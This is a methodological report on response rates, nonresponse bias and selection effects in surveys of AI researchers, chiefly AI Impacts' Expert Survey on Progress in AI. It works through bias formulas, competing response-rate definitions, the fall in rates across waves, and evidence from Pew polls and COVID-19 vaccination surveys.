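# Response rates, nonresponse bias and selection effects in surveys of AI researchers

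## How nonresponse can distort a survey of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers ask them to forecast when machines will match human workers, what that would do to society, and how likely it is to end in disaster. This report focuses most on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, about 15% of the people the organisers reached gave any answers. Other surveys of AI researchers have had response rates between roughly 4% and 20%. Nonresponse can distort the results if the people who didn't reply hold different views from those who did.

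Nonresponse could distort results such as those of a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The survey asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave the worst category 5%, and the mean was 9%. The preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 57.8% of respondents gave it at least 5%, 38% at least 10%, and one in ten at least 25%.

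A median of 5% in the 2022 results means that if the respondents were ranked from least to most worried, the one in the middle would put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* points out that this figure, which is easy to misread, does not mean that 5% of researchers expect catastrophe.

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting, so the figures are a poor guide to what will happen. They are better evidence of what the field believes. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that the answers refute the frequent claim that nobody working in AI worries about existential risk. A few worried researchers would be enough to refute it, and they are not hard to find. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction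 warning*, quoted the researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. But Grace and colleagues also make the larger claim that the concern is "widely held within the AI research community", which includes the people who ignored the invitation.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses 1,321 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI to represent AI researchers, and compares their answers with those of 241 language models. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. How far that result applies to other AI researchers depends on how the respondents came to be in the sample.

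### What counts as nonresponse

Every survey of AI researchers starts from a sampling frame, the list from which the organisers draw the people they invite. For the 2023 ESPAI, it was everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). Unit nonresponse occurs when an invited person answers no questions at all. Item nonresponse occurs when a respondent skips a particular question, and break-off when a respondent starts the survey but leaves before the end. AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, so a person who opened the survey and closed it without answering anything counts as unit nonresponse.

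Item nonresponse and break-off were small in 2023. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary opinion question answered it, and about 95% of respondents reached the end. Some published results have far fewer answers because the organisers showed most questions to a random fraction of respondents to keep the survey short. This does not bias the answers relative to the whole group of respondents. AI Impacts also considered a pessimistic case for the extinction questions, in which the 5% who left early were the least worried people and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the question. The true medians would then lie at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, and the answer at both points is still 5%. The serious uncertainty therefore comes from unit nonresponse, since about 85% of the people reached did not take part.

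People often confuse nonresponse with framing, the effect of a question's wording on the answers. ESPAI's organisers can isolate framing because they assign different wordings to respondents at random. When they asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median was 5%. When they asked about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same thing, the median was 10%, even though the second event is a special case of the first. Random assignment means that both groups were selected in the same way, so the gap must come from the wording or from chance. An open question can give a different impression again. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which over 4,000 researchers answered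 the question "What worries you most about AI?", and its team reports "a very different story" from the one about existential risk. These results need not conflict, since someone can put 5% on extinction and still worry most about misinformation.

The other problem is the choice of whom to invite. ESPAI's frame leaves out engineers who do not publish and researchers who published outside the venues it covers, and a higher response rate would not bring them in. The choice of population can have a very large effect on the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a slightly adapted version of ESPAI's extinction question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The wording, answer format and date also differed, so the audience does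 not account for the whole gap, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are unlikely to represent any wider group.

### Two formulas for the bias

Nonresponse bias is the gap between what respondents say on average and what everyone invited would have said. Call the average answer among respondents R, the average among nonrespondents N, and the average among everyone invited T. Let m be the share of invited people who did not respond. The overall average is a mixture of the two groups:

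T = (1 − m) × R + m × N

Subtracting this from R gives the bias:

R − T = m × (R − N)

The bias is therefore the nonrespondent share multiplied by the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of nonresponse in the 1980 General Social Survey of American adults, uses a version of this formula and concludes that the bias is serious only when both the share and the difference are large. It also concludes that survey organisers know the nonrespondent share but not the nonrespondents' average. For ESPAI in 2023, the nonrespondent share m is about 0.85, so the bias is about 85% of any difference between the two groups.

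This formula treats people as fixed in two camps, which is a little artificial. The same researcher might answer in a quiet week and delete the email in the week of a conference deadline. The second formula allows for this by giving each invited person a response propensity, the probability p that he or she answers under the conditions of that particular survey. Let y be the answer the person would give. Across everyone invited, the expected number of responses is the sum of all the p's, and the expected total of their answers is the sum of all the products p × y. Dividing the second sum by the first gives, approximately, the average that the organisers will see:

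expected R ≈ mean(p × y) / mean(p)

Subtract the true average, mean(y), and put everything over the same denominator:

bias ≈ [mean(p × y) − mean(p) × mean(y)] / mean(p)

The expression in square brackets is the definition of the covariance of p and y, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. So the bias is approximately the covariance of response propensity and opinion, divided by the mean propensity. (It is approximate because the number of responses itself varies by chance.)

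Busy people may answer a survey less often than others, but if busyness is unrelated to their views on AI, the covariance in the second formula is zero and so is the bias. Bias arises when people's reasons for answering or not are related to the answers they would give. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for example, refused to fill in the questionnaire behind Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) because he thought its premise misguided.

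The covariance equals the correlation between p and y multiplied by the standard deviation of each. Answers to ESPAI's main extinction question in 2023 had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Suppose that the answers of everyone invited would have about the same standard deviation, and that the standard deviation of the propensities is as large as their mean. A correlation of 0.1 between propensity and opinion would then shift the mean by 2.3 points, and a correlation of 0.3 would shift it by about 7.

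### The same response rate with and without bias

In a hypothetical survey, the organisers invite 1,000 researchers. Of these, 200 are worried and would give an extremely bad outcome a 30% probability, while the other 800 would give it 5%. Across all 1,000, the mean is 10% and the median is 5%. Two versions of the survey each get 150 responses.

| | Response unrelated to opinion | Response related to opinion |
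|---|---|---|
| Worried people who answer, of 200 | 30 | 90 |
| Unworried people who answer, of 800 | 120 | 60 |
| Response rate | 15% | 15% |
| Mean among respondents | 10% | 20% |
| Mean among nonrespondents | 10% | 8.2% |
| Bias in the mean | 0 | 10 points |
| Median among respondents | 5% | 30% |

In the first version, everyone has a 15% propensity to respond. The respondents therefore resemble the whole group, and losing 85% of the people invited doesn't bias the average. In the second version, the worried have a propensity of 45% and the unworried 7.5%. The first formula gives a bias of 0.85 × (20 − 8.2), or 10 points. The second formula gives the same result, since the covariance of 1.5 divided by the mean propensity of 0.15 is 10.

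The response rate would be the same in both cases, so the organisers could not tell from it alone which survey they had run. The example is deliberately extreme, since the worried are six times as likely to answer. In a milder version, where 60 worried and 90 unworried people answered, the mean would rise to 15%, but the median would stay at 5% because most respondents would still be unworried. The share giving at least 10% would double, from 20% to 40%. ESPAI's headline figures include a mean, a median and several shares, so the same selection can badly distort one of them and leave another unchanged.

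Inviting more people would not reduce the bias. If the organisers invited 10,000 people of the same kind, with the same propensities as in the steep example, they would get 1,500 responses and the mean would still be 20%, because neither formula contains the number of people invited. A larger survey would reduce only the sampling error, the random variation that comes from having a limited number of answers. With 150 responses the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 22%, and with 1,500 from about 19.4% to 20.6%. Both intervals exclude the true value of 10%. *Unit non-response*, an online chapter on survey methods, notes that, in general, this bias does not disappear as the sample grows. The growth of ESPAI from 738 respondents in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023 therefore made its averages more precise as descriptions of the kind of person who responds, but it did not protect those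 averages against bias if such people differ from other researchers.

### Levels, trends and rankings

A survey that gets the level of an opinion wrong can still show correctly whether it is rising or falling. If the bias is the same in both years, subtracting one result from the other removes it. In the steep example, if 100 of the unworried become worried a year later and each group is as likely to respond as before, the true mean rises from 10% to 12.5%, while the survey's mean rises from 20% to 23%. The survey's mean is about ten points too high in both years, but its estimate of the change is only half a point too high.

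Comparing results across years works only if the pattern of response stays the same. If the organisers had run the first version of the invented survey one year and the second version the next, they would have reported a doubling of concern even though nobody had changed their mind. Something similar seems to have happened in American surveys of volunteering. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes work by Abraham and colleagues, who found that people who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys. As response rates fell over the years, volunteers probably made up a growing share of respondents, which would explain why measured volunteering did not show the decline seen in other measures of community life.

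Nonresponse could also distort ESPAI's trends. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents giving at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%. The expansion of the sampling frame from two venues to six is an unlikely cause, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample. Break-off, where respondents quit partway through, is harder to rule out. Only 73% of respondents finished in 2022, against 95% in 2023, and only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered this question. If all the others would have answered below 10%, the 2022 share would have been about 36%, and there would have been no fall. That assumption is extreme, but the separate extinction questions are another reason for caution about the trend, because their medians did not change between the two years and their means changed by about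 a percentage point or less.

Rankings can also withstand some kinds of nonresponse bias. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, and 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion and 71% for worsening economic inequality. If people who worry about AI in general were more likely to respond, all of these shares would be too high, but the order could easily stay the same. A bias towards people with one particular worry would be more likely to change it. When the scenarios are ranked by extreme concern, the two about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals come seventh and tenth. If the survey attracted too many people who fear losing control of AI, as is usually suspected, correcting for this would, if anything, push those two further down and leave misinformation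 first.

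## Working out a survey's response rate and tracing its fall

The 15% response rate of the 2023 ESPAI is one of several that could be calculated from the same fieldwork. Grace and colleagues began with about 21,800 names from papers published at the six venues in 2022, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. When they sent the invitations in October 2023, 1,607 emails bounced or failed, which left 18,459 working addresses. Of the people invited, 3,270 opened the survey, 2,778 answered at least one question and 2,650 finished. Qualtrics, the survey software, assigns the label "finished", which appears to mean that the person saw the last question, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

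A response rate is the number of people who answered divided by the number who could have answered. Both numbers are debatable, and the table shows every combination that these counts allow.

| | All names (about 21,800) | Addresses found (20,066) | Working addresses (18,459) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the survey (3,270) | 15.0% | 16.3% | 17.7% |
| Answered at least one question (2,778) | 12.7% | 13.8% | 15.0% |
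| Finished (2,650) | 12.2% | 13.2% | 14.4% |

The top row is hard to defend as a response rate because it includes 492 people who answered nothing and so count as unit nonresponse. The other six rows range from 12.2% to 15.0%, and the published figure is the highest of these, 15.0%.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for survey researchers in the United States, publishes standard definitions to make such figures comparable. Organisers first sort everyone on their list into four groups: complete responses (I), partial responses (P), eligible people who did not respond (N), and people whose eligibility they could not establish (U). They then choose a value e for the share of the uncertain group that was really eligible:

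response rate = I / (I + P + N + e × U)

AAPOR's Response Rate 1 (RR1) sets e at 1, which counts every case of unknown eligibility as an eligible nonrespondent. RR3 uses an estimate of e, and RR5 sets it at 0. RR2, RR4 and RR6 are the same three rates with partial responses added to the numerator.

For the 2023 ESPAI, I is 2,650, P is 128 and N is 15,681. Only the 1,607 failed addresses could count towards U. This gives 13.2% for RR1, 13.8% for RR2, 14.4% for RR5 and 15.0% for RR6. AI Impacts' 15% is therefore an RR6, the highest of the four. A strict reading favours RR2, because the people whose emails bounced had still published at one of the six venues, which was the only condition for being on the list. A bounce shows only that the address was dead. AAPOR also lets organisers decide how much of a questionnaire makes a partial response, provided that they state their rule. AI Impacts required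 only one answer, the most lenient rule possible, but a stricter rule would exclude at most 128 people and lower the rate by at most 0.7 percentage points.

The choice of definition makes little difference to the possible bias. The survey lacks the opinions of 85% of the people with working addresses, or 87% of all the people named. If respondents and nonrespondents differed by ten points on some question, the bias would be 8.5 points by the first count and 8.7 by the second. The definition matters more when comparing response rates between surveys.

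### Other surveys of the same profession

The survey that University College London (UCL) ran in 2024 has two published response rates, 4% and 7.6%, both correct but taken from different stages of the count. AI Impacts cites the 4% in defending ESPAI's methods, contrasting it with its own 15%. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the 7.6%. The UCL team emailed 99,516 people, drawn at random from people who had written AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv since 2020. It offered no payment and sent two reminders. Of those emailed, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 (5.3%) completed it. The team kept only the completed surveys in which the person had clicked "yes" on the consent form. That left 4,260 responses (4.3%), on which *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) is based.

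The comparison of 15% with 4% therefore uses a lenient count for ESPAI and a strict one for UCL. Dividing finished surveys by all the addresses used gives 13.2% for ESPAI and 5.3% for UCL. Counting everyone who opened or started the survey gives 16.3% and 7.6%. ESPAI's rate is thus between two and two and a half times UCL's, compared with nearly four times in AI Impacts' figures. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because O'Donovan and colleagues make no deduction for dead addresses, and a list reaching back to 2020 probably had many.

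A 2019 survey also has two published response rates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a rate of 20%, with 524 responses from 2,652 people who had papers at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, the two machine-learning conferences that ESPAI also relied on until 2022. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports 524 responses from 3,030 people, or 17%. The larger denominator includes people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI and were contacted again. The 2022 paper counts these people separately, as 84 responses from 352 people. If the 84 are in addition to the 524, the combined rate was still 20%. If the 524 already includes them, only 440 of the 2,652 new people responded, which is 17%. Neither paper makes clear which is right. The rate for the forecasts themselves is lower still. Of the 524 respondents,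 214 skipped the forecasting questions, and after a few other exclusions 296 people remained, or 11% of the new people contacted.

Two other surveys had response rates closer to UCL's. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers by Michael and colleagues, in which 327 people from a target population of 6,323 took part. The target population is everyone the organisers hoped to represent, and its size may differ from the number of people they emailed. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of AI scientists by Bao and colleagues that had 2,352 respondents and a response rate of 8%, which implies about 29,000 invitations.

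| Survey | People counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, new contacts | 524 responses | 2,652 authors contacted | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, all contacts | 524 responses | 3,030 researchers contacted | 17% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 participants | 6,323 in the target population | 5% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 with at least one answer | 18,459 working addresses | 15% |
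| UCL, 2024, started | 7,595 | 99,516 authors emailed | 7.6% |
| UCL, 2024, analysed | 4,260 | 99,516 authors emailed | 4.3% |
| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 respondents | about 29,000 (implied) | 8% |

To set the 2026 survey that Sandle reported beside those in the table, a reader would need both its numerator and its denominator.

### Whether 15% is low for a survey of this size

AI Impacts argues that 15% is typical or even high for a survey like ESPAI. Its main evidence is Hamilton's *Online Survey Response Rates and Times* (2003), which analyzed 199 online surveys. Hamilton found a median response rate of 26%, but rates were lower for longer invitation lists, and lists of more than 20,000 people could expect around 10%. The 2023 ESPAI had 20,066 addresses, so its 15% rate was about one and a half times what Hamilton's analysis would predict.

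The comparison is weaker than it looks. Hamilton's analysis is a white paper offering guidance to industry, from the website of the online survey company SuperSurvey, and it was twenty years old when the 2023 ESPAI went out. If response rates have fallen since 2003, as they have in many kinds of survey, Hamilton's figures are too high for today and ESPAI's rate is better than the comparison suggests. But Hamilton's surveys were not specifically surveys of scientists, let alone of AI researchers. ESPAI's organisers also sent four reminders and offered $50, which many people who send a questionnaire to 20,000 addresses do not do, so a rate above the norm for mass mailings is roughly what they should have got.

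AI Impacts also applies the benchmark slightly inconsistently. It counts dead addresses in the size of the 2023 list, which would not exceed 20,000 without them, but excludes them when calculating the 15% response rate. Including them in both gives a rate of 13.8%, still above 10%.

The other surveys of AI researchers are a better comparison, since they cover the same profession within the past decade. The 2023 ESPAI's response rate is in the middle of the group, lower than that of the 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors but about twice as high as those of the large mailings by UCL and by Bao and colleagues. AI Impacts is therefore right that 15% is not unusual, but these surveys are better evidence for that than Hamilton's paper.

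### The fall from 2016 to 2024

ESPAI's response rate has fallen with each wave for which a rate is available. The first wave, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents and a rate of about 21%, implying roughly 1,650 invitations. The second, in 2022, had 738 respondents and a rate of 17%, implying about 4,300 invitations.

| Wave | Venues | People contacted | Respondents | Response rate | Days open |
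|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | about 1,650 | 352 | 21% | 56 |
| 2022 | 2 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 52 |
| 2023 | 6 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 9 for most people |

The response rate fell between 2022 and 2023 only if people who gave up partway are counted. In 2022, 536 people finished the survey, about 12% of those contacted, compared with 14% in 2023. The rate rose under AAPOR's odd-numbered definitions, which count only complete responses. About 13% of the people contacted in 2022 answered the question on the long-run impact of HLMI, compared with about 15% in 2023, so the 2023 survey has slightly less missing data on that question despite its lower headline rate.

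AI Impacts has now published the results of the 2024 wave, which it was still describing as coming soon in October 2025. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in its title, but its summary does not give the number of invitations. In its account of its methods, AI Impacts says that "tens of thousands" of people who had not responded in 2024 received a link for explaining why. If the organisers contacted at least 20,000 people, 1,580 respondents would make a response rate of 8% or less, about half the rate of the year before. That is an inference from a loose phrase, and a stricter rule for counting respondents could account for part of the gap. But the number of respondents fell by 43% in a year, and only a much shorter list of invitees would explain that without a fall in the response rate.

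### Possible causes of the fall

Chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 21% to 17% or the drop from 17% to 15%. Each is a little over three standard errors, or three times the variation that chance alone would typically produce with lists of this length.

The extra venues can't explain most of the fall either, because four of the six percentage points had gone by 2022, when the organisers were still writing only to NeurIPS and ICML authors. But the people at those conferences had changed. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors because a different survey was using the other half, so the full list would have had about 8,700 names, five times as many as in 2016. A field that grows that fast has many newcomers, who may treat a survey about their profession differently from the people who were there before.

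The venues added in 2023 could plausibly explain the last two points of the fall, from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that 1,895 of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey had published at NeurIPS or ICML. If these people were as likely as the rest to answer at least one question, about 1,610 of them became respondents. The number of authors from the two conferences on the 2023 list is unknown. If it was 8,700, as in 2022, their response rate would have risen to 18.5%, and a rate of about 12% among authors from the added venues would have pulled the average down. If the number had grown by about 9%, their rate would have been 17%, the same as in 2022. Their rate would have fallen as far as the overall 15% only if the number had grown by at least 23% or so. The response rate among the original population therefore quite possibly did not fall at all between 2022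 and 2023. AI Impacts could settle this by counting its invitations by venue.

The length of the list is a less convincing cause, despite Hamilton's finding, because invited researchers don't know how many others were invited. Long lists probably go with low response because their owners tend to take less care over addresses and write less personal emails, but AI Impacts says it wrote to people individually. Its list grew because it covered more of the field, which again raises the question of who was on it.

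The effect of repeat invitations and survey fatigue is harder to judge. Researchers who publish every year at NeurIPS may by now have received several survey requests, from ESPAI and from others. The 2019 results show little sign of fatigue: 24% of the people who had answered in 2016 answered again, against 17% to 20% of the new contacts. But a much higher rate might have been expected from people who had already answered once, though some had presumably changed jobs and email addresses. The move to six venues in 2023 should also have lowered the share of people who had seen ESPAI before, yet the headline rate still fell. Fatigue is a more plausible explanation for 2024, if the rate really halved, because the organisers had invited researchers from all six venues only a year earlier.

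A cleaner test of fatigue is available, thanks to the random split in 2022. Many of the 2021 authors must have published again in 2022 and so landed on the 2023 list. A coin toss, in effect, had decided which of them received an ESPAI invitation in 2022 and which received the other survey's. If the first group responded less often in 2023, the earlier ESPAI invitation would be to blame. (The comparison would miss any weariness that both surveys caused equally.)

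Spam filtering is even harder to detect, because a bounced email counts as a failure but an email in a spam folder looks just like one that somebody read and ignored. If filters had hidden a fifth of the 2023 invitations, the response rate among people who saw one would have been 19%. Filters could account for the whole fall from 17% to 15% if they caught about one in nine of the emails that used to arrive. Organisers can check for this by including test accounts at the main email providers in their mailing. Losses to filters would also be less worrying than refusals, since filtering shouldn't depend on whether a researcher is sceptical or worried about AI.

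The fieldwork also changed in several ways. The first two waves stayed open for over seven weeks. In 2023 most people received their invitation on October 15 and had until October 24 to respond, with reminders on the 17th, 20th, 22nd and 23rd. Anyone who was travelling or facing a deadline that week could have missed the entire survey. In 2022 the first invitations brought in only 8–9%, and further emails doubled that to about 17%, so compressing the reminders into nine days could easily have lowered the response rate by two percentage points. The organisers also paid respondents $50 in 2023, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. Unless the earlier waves offered more, the fall would have been larger without this payment. Payment is the only one of these possible causes whose effect the organisers measured by random assignment within a wave. The shorter window and the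 new reminder schedule were introduced at the same time as the new venues, so the published totals don't show how much each change contributed to the fall.

### How much six points matter

The fall in the response rate has little direct effect on bias. The rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023, so nonrespondents rose from 79% to 85% of the people contacted. If respondents and nonrespondents differed by ten points in both years, the bias grew from 7.9 points to 8.5. The fall alone is therefore not a reason to trust the 2023 survey less than the 2016 one.

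The fall in response rate could distort the results more if it changed the kind of person who responds. Suppose that 21 of every 100 people invited to an early wave respond, and eight of them (38%) are worried about some risk. By a later wave, only 15 in 100 respond. If the missing six are a typical mixture, the share of worried respondents stays at about 38%. It rises to 53% (eight out of 15) if all six were unworried, and falls to 13% (two out of 15) if all six were worried. A six-point fall in the response rate can therefore create or hide a large trend if it is very one-sided. ESPAI shows no sign of anything so extreme, since the median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three waves, but a real change in opinion could have cancelled out a change in who responded.

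If the response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 8% in 2024, the nonrespondent share would rise only from 85% to 92%, so the direct effect would again be small. But nearly half of the people who would have responded under 2023 conditions would no longer have done so, which leaves more room for a change in who responds. Before reading any shift between the 2023 and 2024 answers as a change of mind among AI researchers, one would want to know whether the people who dropped out resembled those who stayed.

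## Whether a low response rate means a biased result

Survey methodologists have been testing since the late 1990s whether low response rates lead to wrong answers, and they have mostly found that the rate is a poor guide. Groves, Brick and colleagues (2008) said so in *Issues Facing the Field*, and added that both the profession and the public had learned to rely on response rates anyway.

To test this, researchers need some information about the people who didn't answer, which they can get from official records, from the list used to draw the sample, or by following up with nonrespondents. In 2006 the methodologist Robert Groves pooled 30 studies of this kind and found that the nonresponse rate explained only about 11% of the variation in bias. Two years later Groves and Emilia Peytcheva did the same with 59 studies containing 959 estimates and, according to the National Research Council,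 found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias.

A survey has one response rate, but its bias differs from question to question. In the covariance formula, the mean propensity is the same for every question, while the covariance between propensity and answer varies. Most of the variation that Groves and Peytcheva found was between questions in the same survey, which no single figure for the whole survey can explain. For example, one part of an American health survey tested for diabetes by photographing people's eyes. The people who skipped it were 59% more likely to report poor or fair health than respondents to the main survey. This put that part's results on health at serious risk of bias, but not necessarily results on a subject unrelated to health.

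The weak correlation does not rule out the response rate as a useful indicator of bias. If most of the variation in bias is between questions in the same survey, no survey-level figure could have predicted the bias of individual questions well, but the response rate might still predict a survey's average bias fairly well. The National Research Council also points out that a lower response rate always increases the potential for bias, even when the actual bias stays small.

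### What happened when pollsters tried harder

Another test is to run the same questionnaire twice, once quickly and once with much more effort. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has done this three times with national telephone surveys. Scott Keeter and colleagues reported the 1997 comparison in *Consequences of Reducing Nonresponse in a National Telephone Survey* (2000). The standard survey took five days, and interviewers spoke to whichever adults were at home. The rigorous one took eight weeks, and interviewers chose at random among all adults in the household. In 2003 Pew ran the rigorous version for almost five months. For the third comparison, described in Pew's *Assessing the Representativeness of Public Opinion Surveys* (2012), it also paid respondents, wrote to households that had refused, and used interviewers who were good at persuading reluctant people.

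| Year | Response rate, standard | Response rate, high effort | Differences between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 36.0% | 60.6% | About 2 points on average over 91 comparisons, none above 9 |
| 2003 | 25% | 50% | 77 of 84 statistically indistinguishable, the other seven 4 to 8 points |
| 2012 | 9% | 22% | 28 of 40 no more than 2 points, none above 4 |

In 1997 there was little difference even in attitudes towards surveys, where one would most expect reluctant people to stand out.

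An important limitation of these experiments is that they include nobody who refused to the end. They compare people who answer easily with a mixture of easy and reluctant respondents. The rigorous survey of 1997 missed almost 40% of its sample, and the 2012 one missed 78%. If the people who never answer differ from everyone who eventually does, both versions of the survey will be wrong in the same direction and will agree with each other.

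In 2012, Pew Research Center's extra effort to reach people probably brought in more respondents of much the same kind. In its standard telephone survey, 55% of respondents said they had volunteered through an organisation in the past year, compared with 27% in the government's Current Population Survey, which has a far higher response rate. Across 40 comparisons, no answer differed by more than four points between the standard survey and Pew's high-effort telephone survey. Unless Pew left volunteering out of those comparisons, the high-effort figure was at least 24 points above the government's.

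### Which answers held up against outside records

Outside records can reveal an error that both versions of a survey share. *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys* (Keeter, Hatley and colleagues, 2017) compared Pew's telephone polls, which by then had a response rate of about 9%, with government-funded surveys, most of which had rates of 60% or more. The table gives some of the results, ordered by the size of the gap.

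| Share of American adults who | Telephone polls | Benchmark survey |
|---|---|---|
| worked with neighbours on a local problem | 46% | 8% |
| contacted a public official | 25% | 10% |
| took part in a civic or service association | 15% | 6% |
| rate their health excellent or very good | 51% | 59% |
| are registered to vote (2014, eligible adults) | 70% | 63% |
| vote in all or almost all local elections | 37% | 32% |
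| call themselves conservative | 36% | 33% |
| call themselves moderate | 34% | 36% |
| have no religion | 23% | 22% |

One organisation produced all the figures in the middle column at similar response rates, yet their errors range from 1 to 38 points. The largest errors are in measures of public-spirited behaviour, such as volunteering, because people who do these things also tend to be more willing to answer surveys.

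Party loyalty has no such connection with answering the phone. Over 25 years, the polls' figures for Democrats and Republicans differed from those of the General Social Survey by about 1.5 points on average. Keeter and colleagues also compared respondents with nonrespondents by matching the mobile numbers called for a 2016 survey to a commercial database of voters. Registered Democrats made up 20% of both the 630 respondents and the 7,068 nonrespondents they could match. Registered Republicans made up 14% of the respondents and 13% of the nonrespondents. But 49% of the respondents had voted in the 2014 elections, compared with 33% of the nonrespondents.

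These errors did not grow as response rates fell, at least where Pew had the data to check. Its polls overstated voter registration by a similar amount in 1996, when 37% of people responded, and in 2014, when 9% did.

These findings are encouraging for surveys with low response rates, but only partly for ESPAI. Pew weights its polls to match the population on education, age, race and other traits, and Keeter and colleagues attribute the polls' accuracy partly to that weighting. The polls also cover the general public, whose reasons for ignoring a pollster have little to do with most of the questions. ESPAI asks researchers about their own profession, so their reasons for not responding may be more closely related to the answers they would have given.

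Some of the AI Impacts survey's questions are probably more like Pew's question about party loyalty, and others more like its question about volunteering. It is hard to see why a researcher's guess about when AI will write a bestselling novel would affect whether they answer the survey email. How much they have thought about the social effects of AI could easily affect it, so the survey may well overstate how much thought the field has given to those effects. Beliefs about extinction fall somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from Pew's results.

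### Large samples with large errors

American surveys of vaccination in 2021 are the best-known counterexample to the reassuring findings. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of adults who had received a first dose against COVID-19. A survey of Facebook users, run with the Delphi research group, collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 per wave, and an Axios-Ipsos poll about 1,000. By mid-May the Facebook survey was 17 points too high, Household Pulse was 14 points too high, and the small poll was off by 4.2 points. The two big surveys had very small margins of error, much smaller than their actual errors.

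The Census Bureau sent each wave of Household Pulse to roughly a million people, which implies a response rate of 7% or 8%. Axios-Ipsos had a rate of about 50%, counting only people who had already joined Ipsos's panel. The survey with the lower response rate did much worse here. But Ipsos also recruited its panel by post and gave tablets to members without internet access, so the response rate wasn't the only difference. Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues examined three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the official figure.

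Researchers have found similar errors in other countries. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37% for an Indian survey with a median of 25,000 respondents, and 14% for another with about 2,700. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* covers 34 German surveys. Of these, 29 differed significantly from the official vaccination rate, and 24 of those overstated it. The median error was 9.8 points.

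These studies also weaken the argument that a biased survey can at least show trends. The errors in the American surveys were only a few points in January 2021 and grew through the spring, so the surveys exaggerated the increase as well as the level. In Germany, seven of the eight earliest surveys gave figures that were too low, while most later errors were overestimates. Bradley and colleagues explain how the error can change even if people's willingness to answer surveys doesn't. Vaccination depended at first on eligibility rules and later more on personal choice, and people who chose to be vaccinated may also have been more likely to answer surveys.

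Something similar could happen to ESPAI. Suppose worry about AI was once spread roughly at random among researchers, then became concentrated among those who follow public debates and like to take part in them. The survey would then show concern rising faster than it really had, even if the response rate stayed constant and the same people answered.

The two big surveys also ranked the American states poorly at first. In March 2021 the rank correlation between their order and the official one was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. By May it had risen to between 0.7 and 0.8.

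### The data defect correlation

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for errors of this kind:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the number of people who could have answered, n is the number who did, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers that all N people would give. The remaining term, ρ, is the data defect correlation, which is the correlation between those answers and a variable that is 1 for people who responded and 0 for people who didn't. The formula is a version of the covariance formula that uses whether each person responded instead of their propensity to respond. This makes it exact, provided that people's recorded answers are their real ones.

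For the 2023 ESPAI, n is 2,778. Bradley and colleagues argue that when the error comes from nonresponse, the relevant population is the people invited, since nobody else had a chance to respond. N is therefore 18,459, the number of people with working addresses. The middle term is the square root of 15,681 / 2,778, or 2.38, so the error in any average is 2.38 × ρ × σ.

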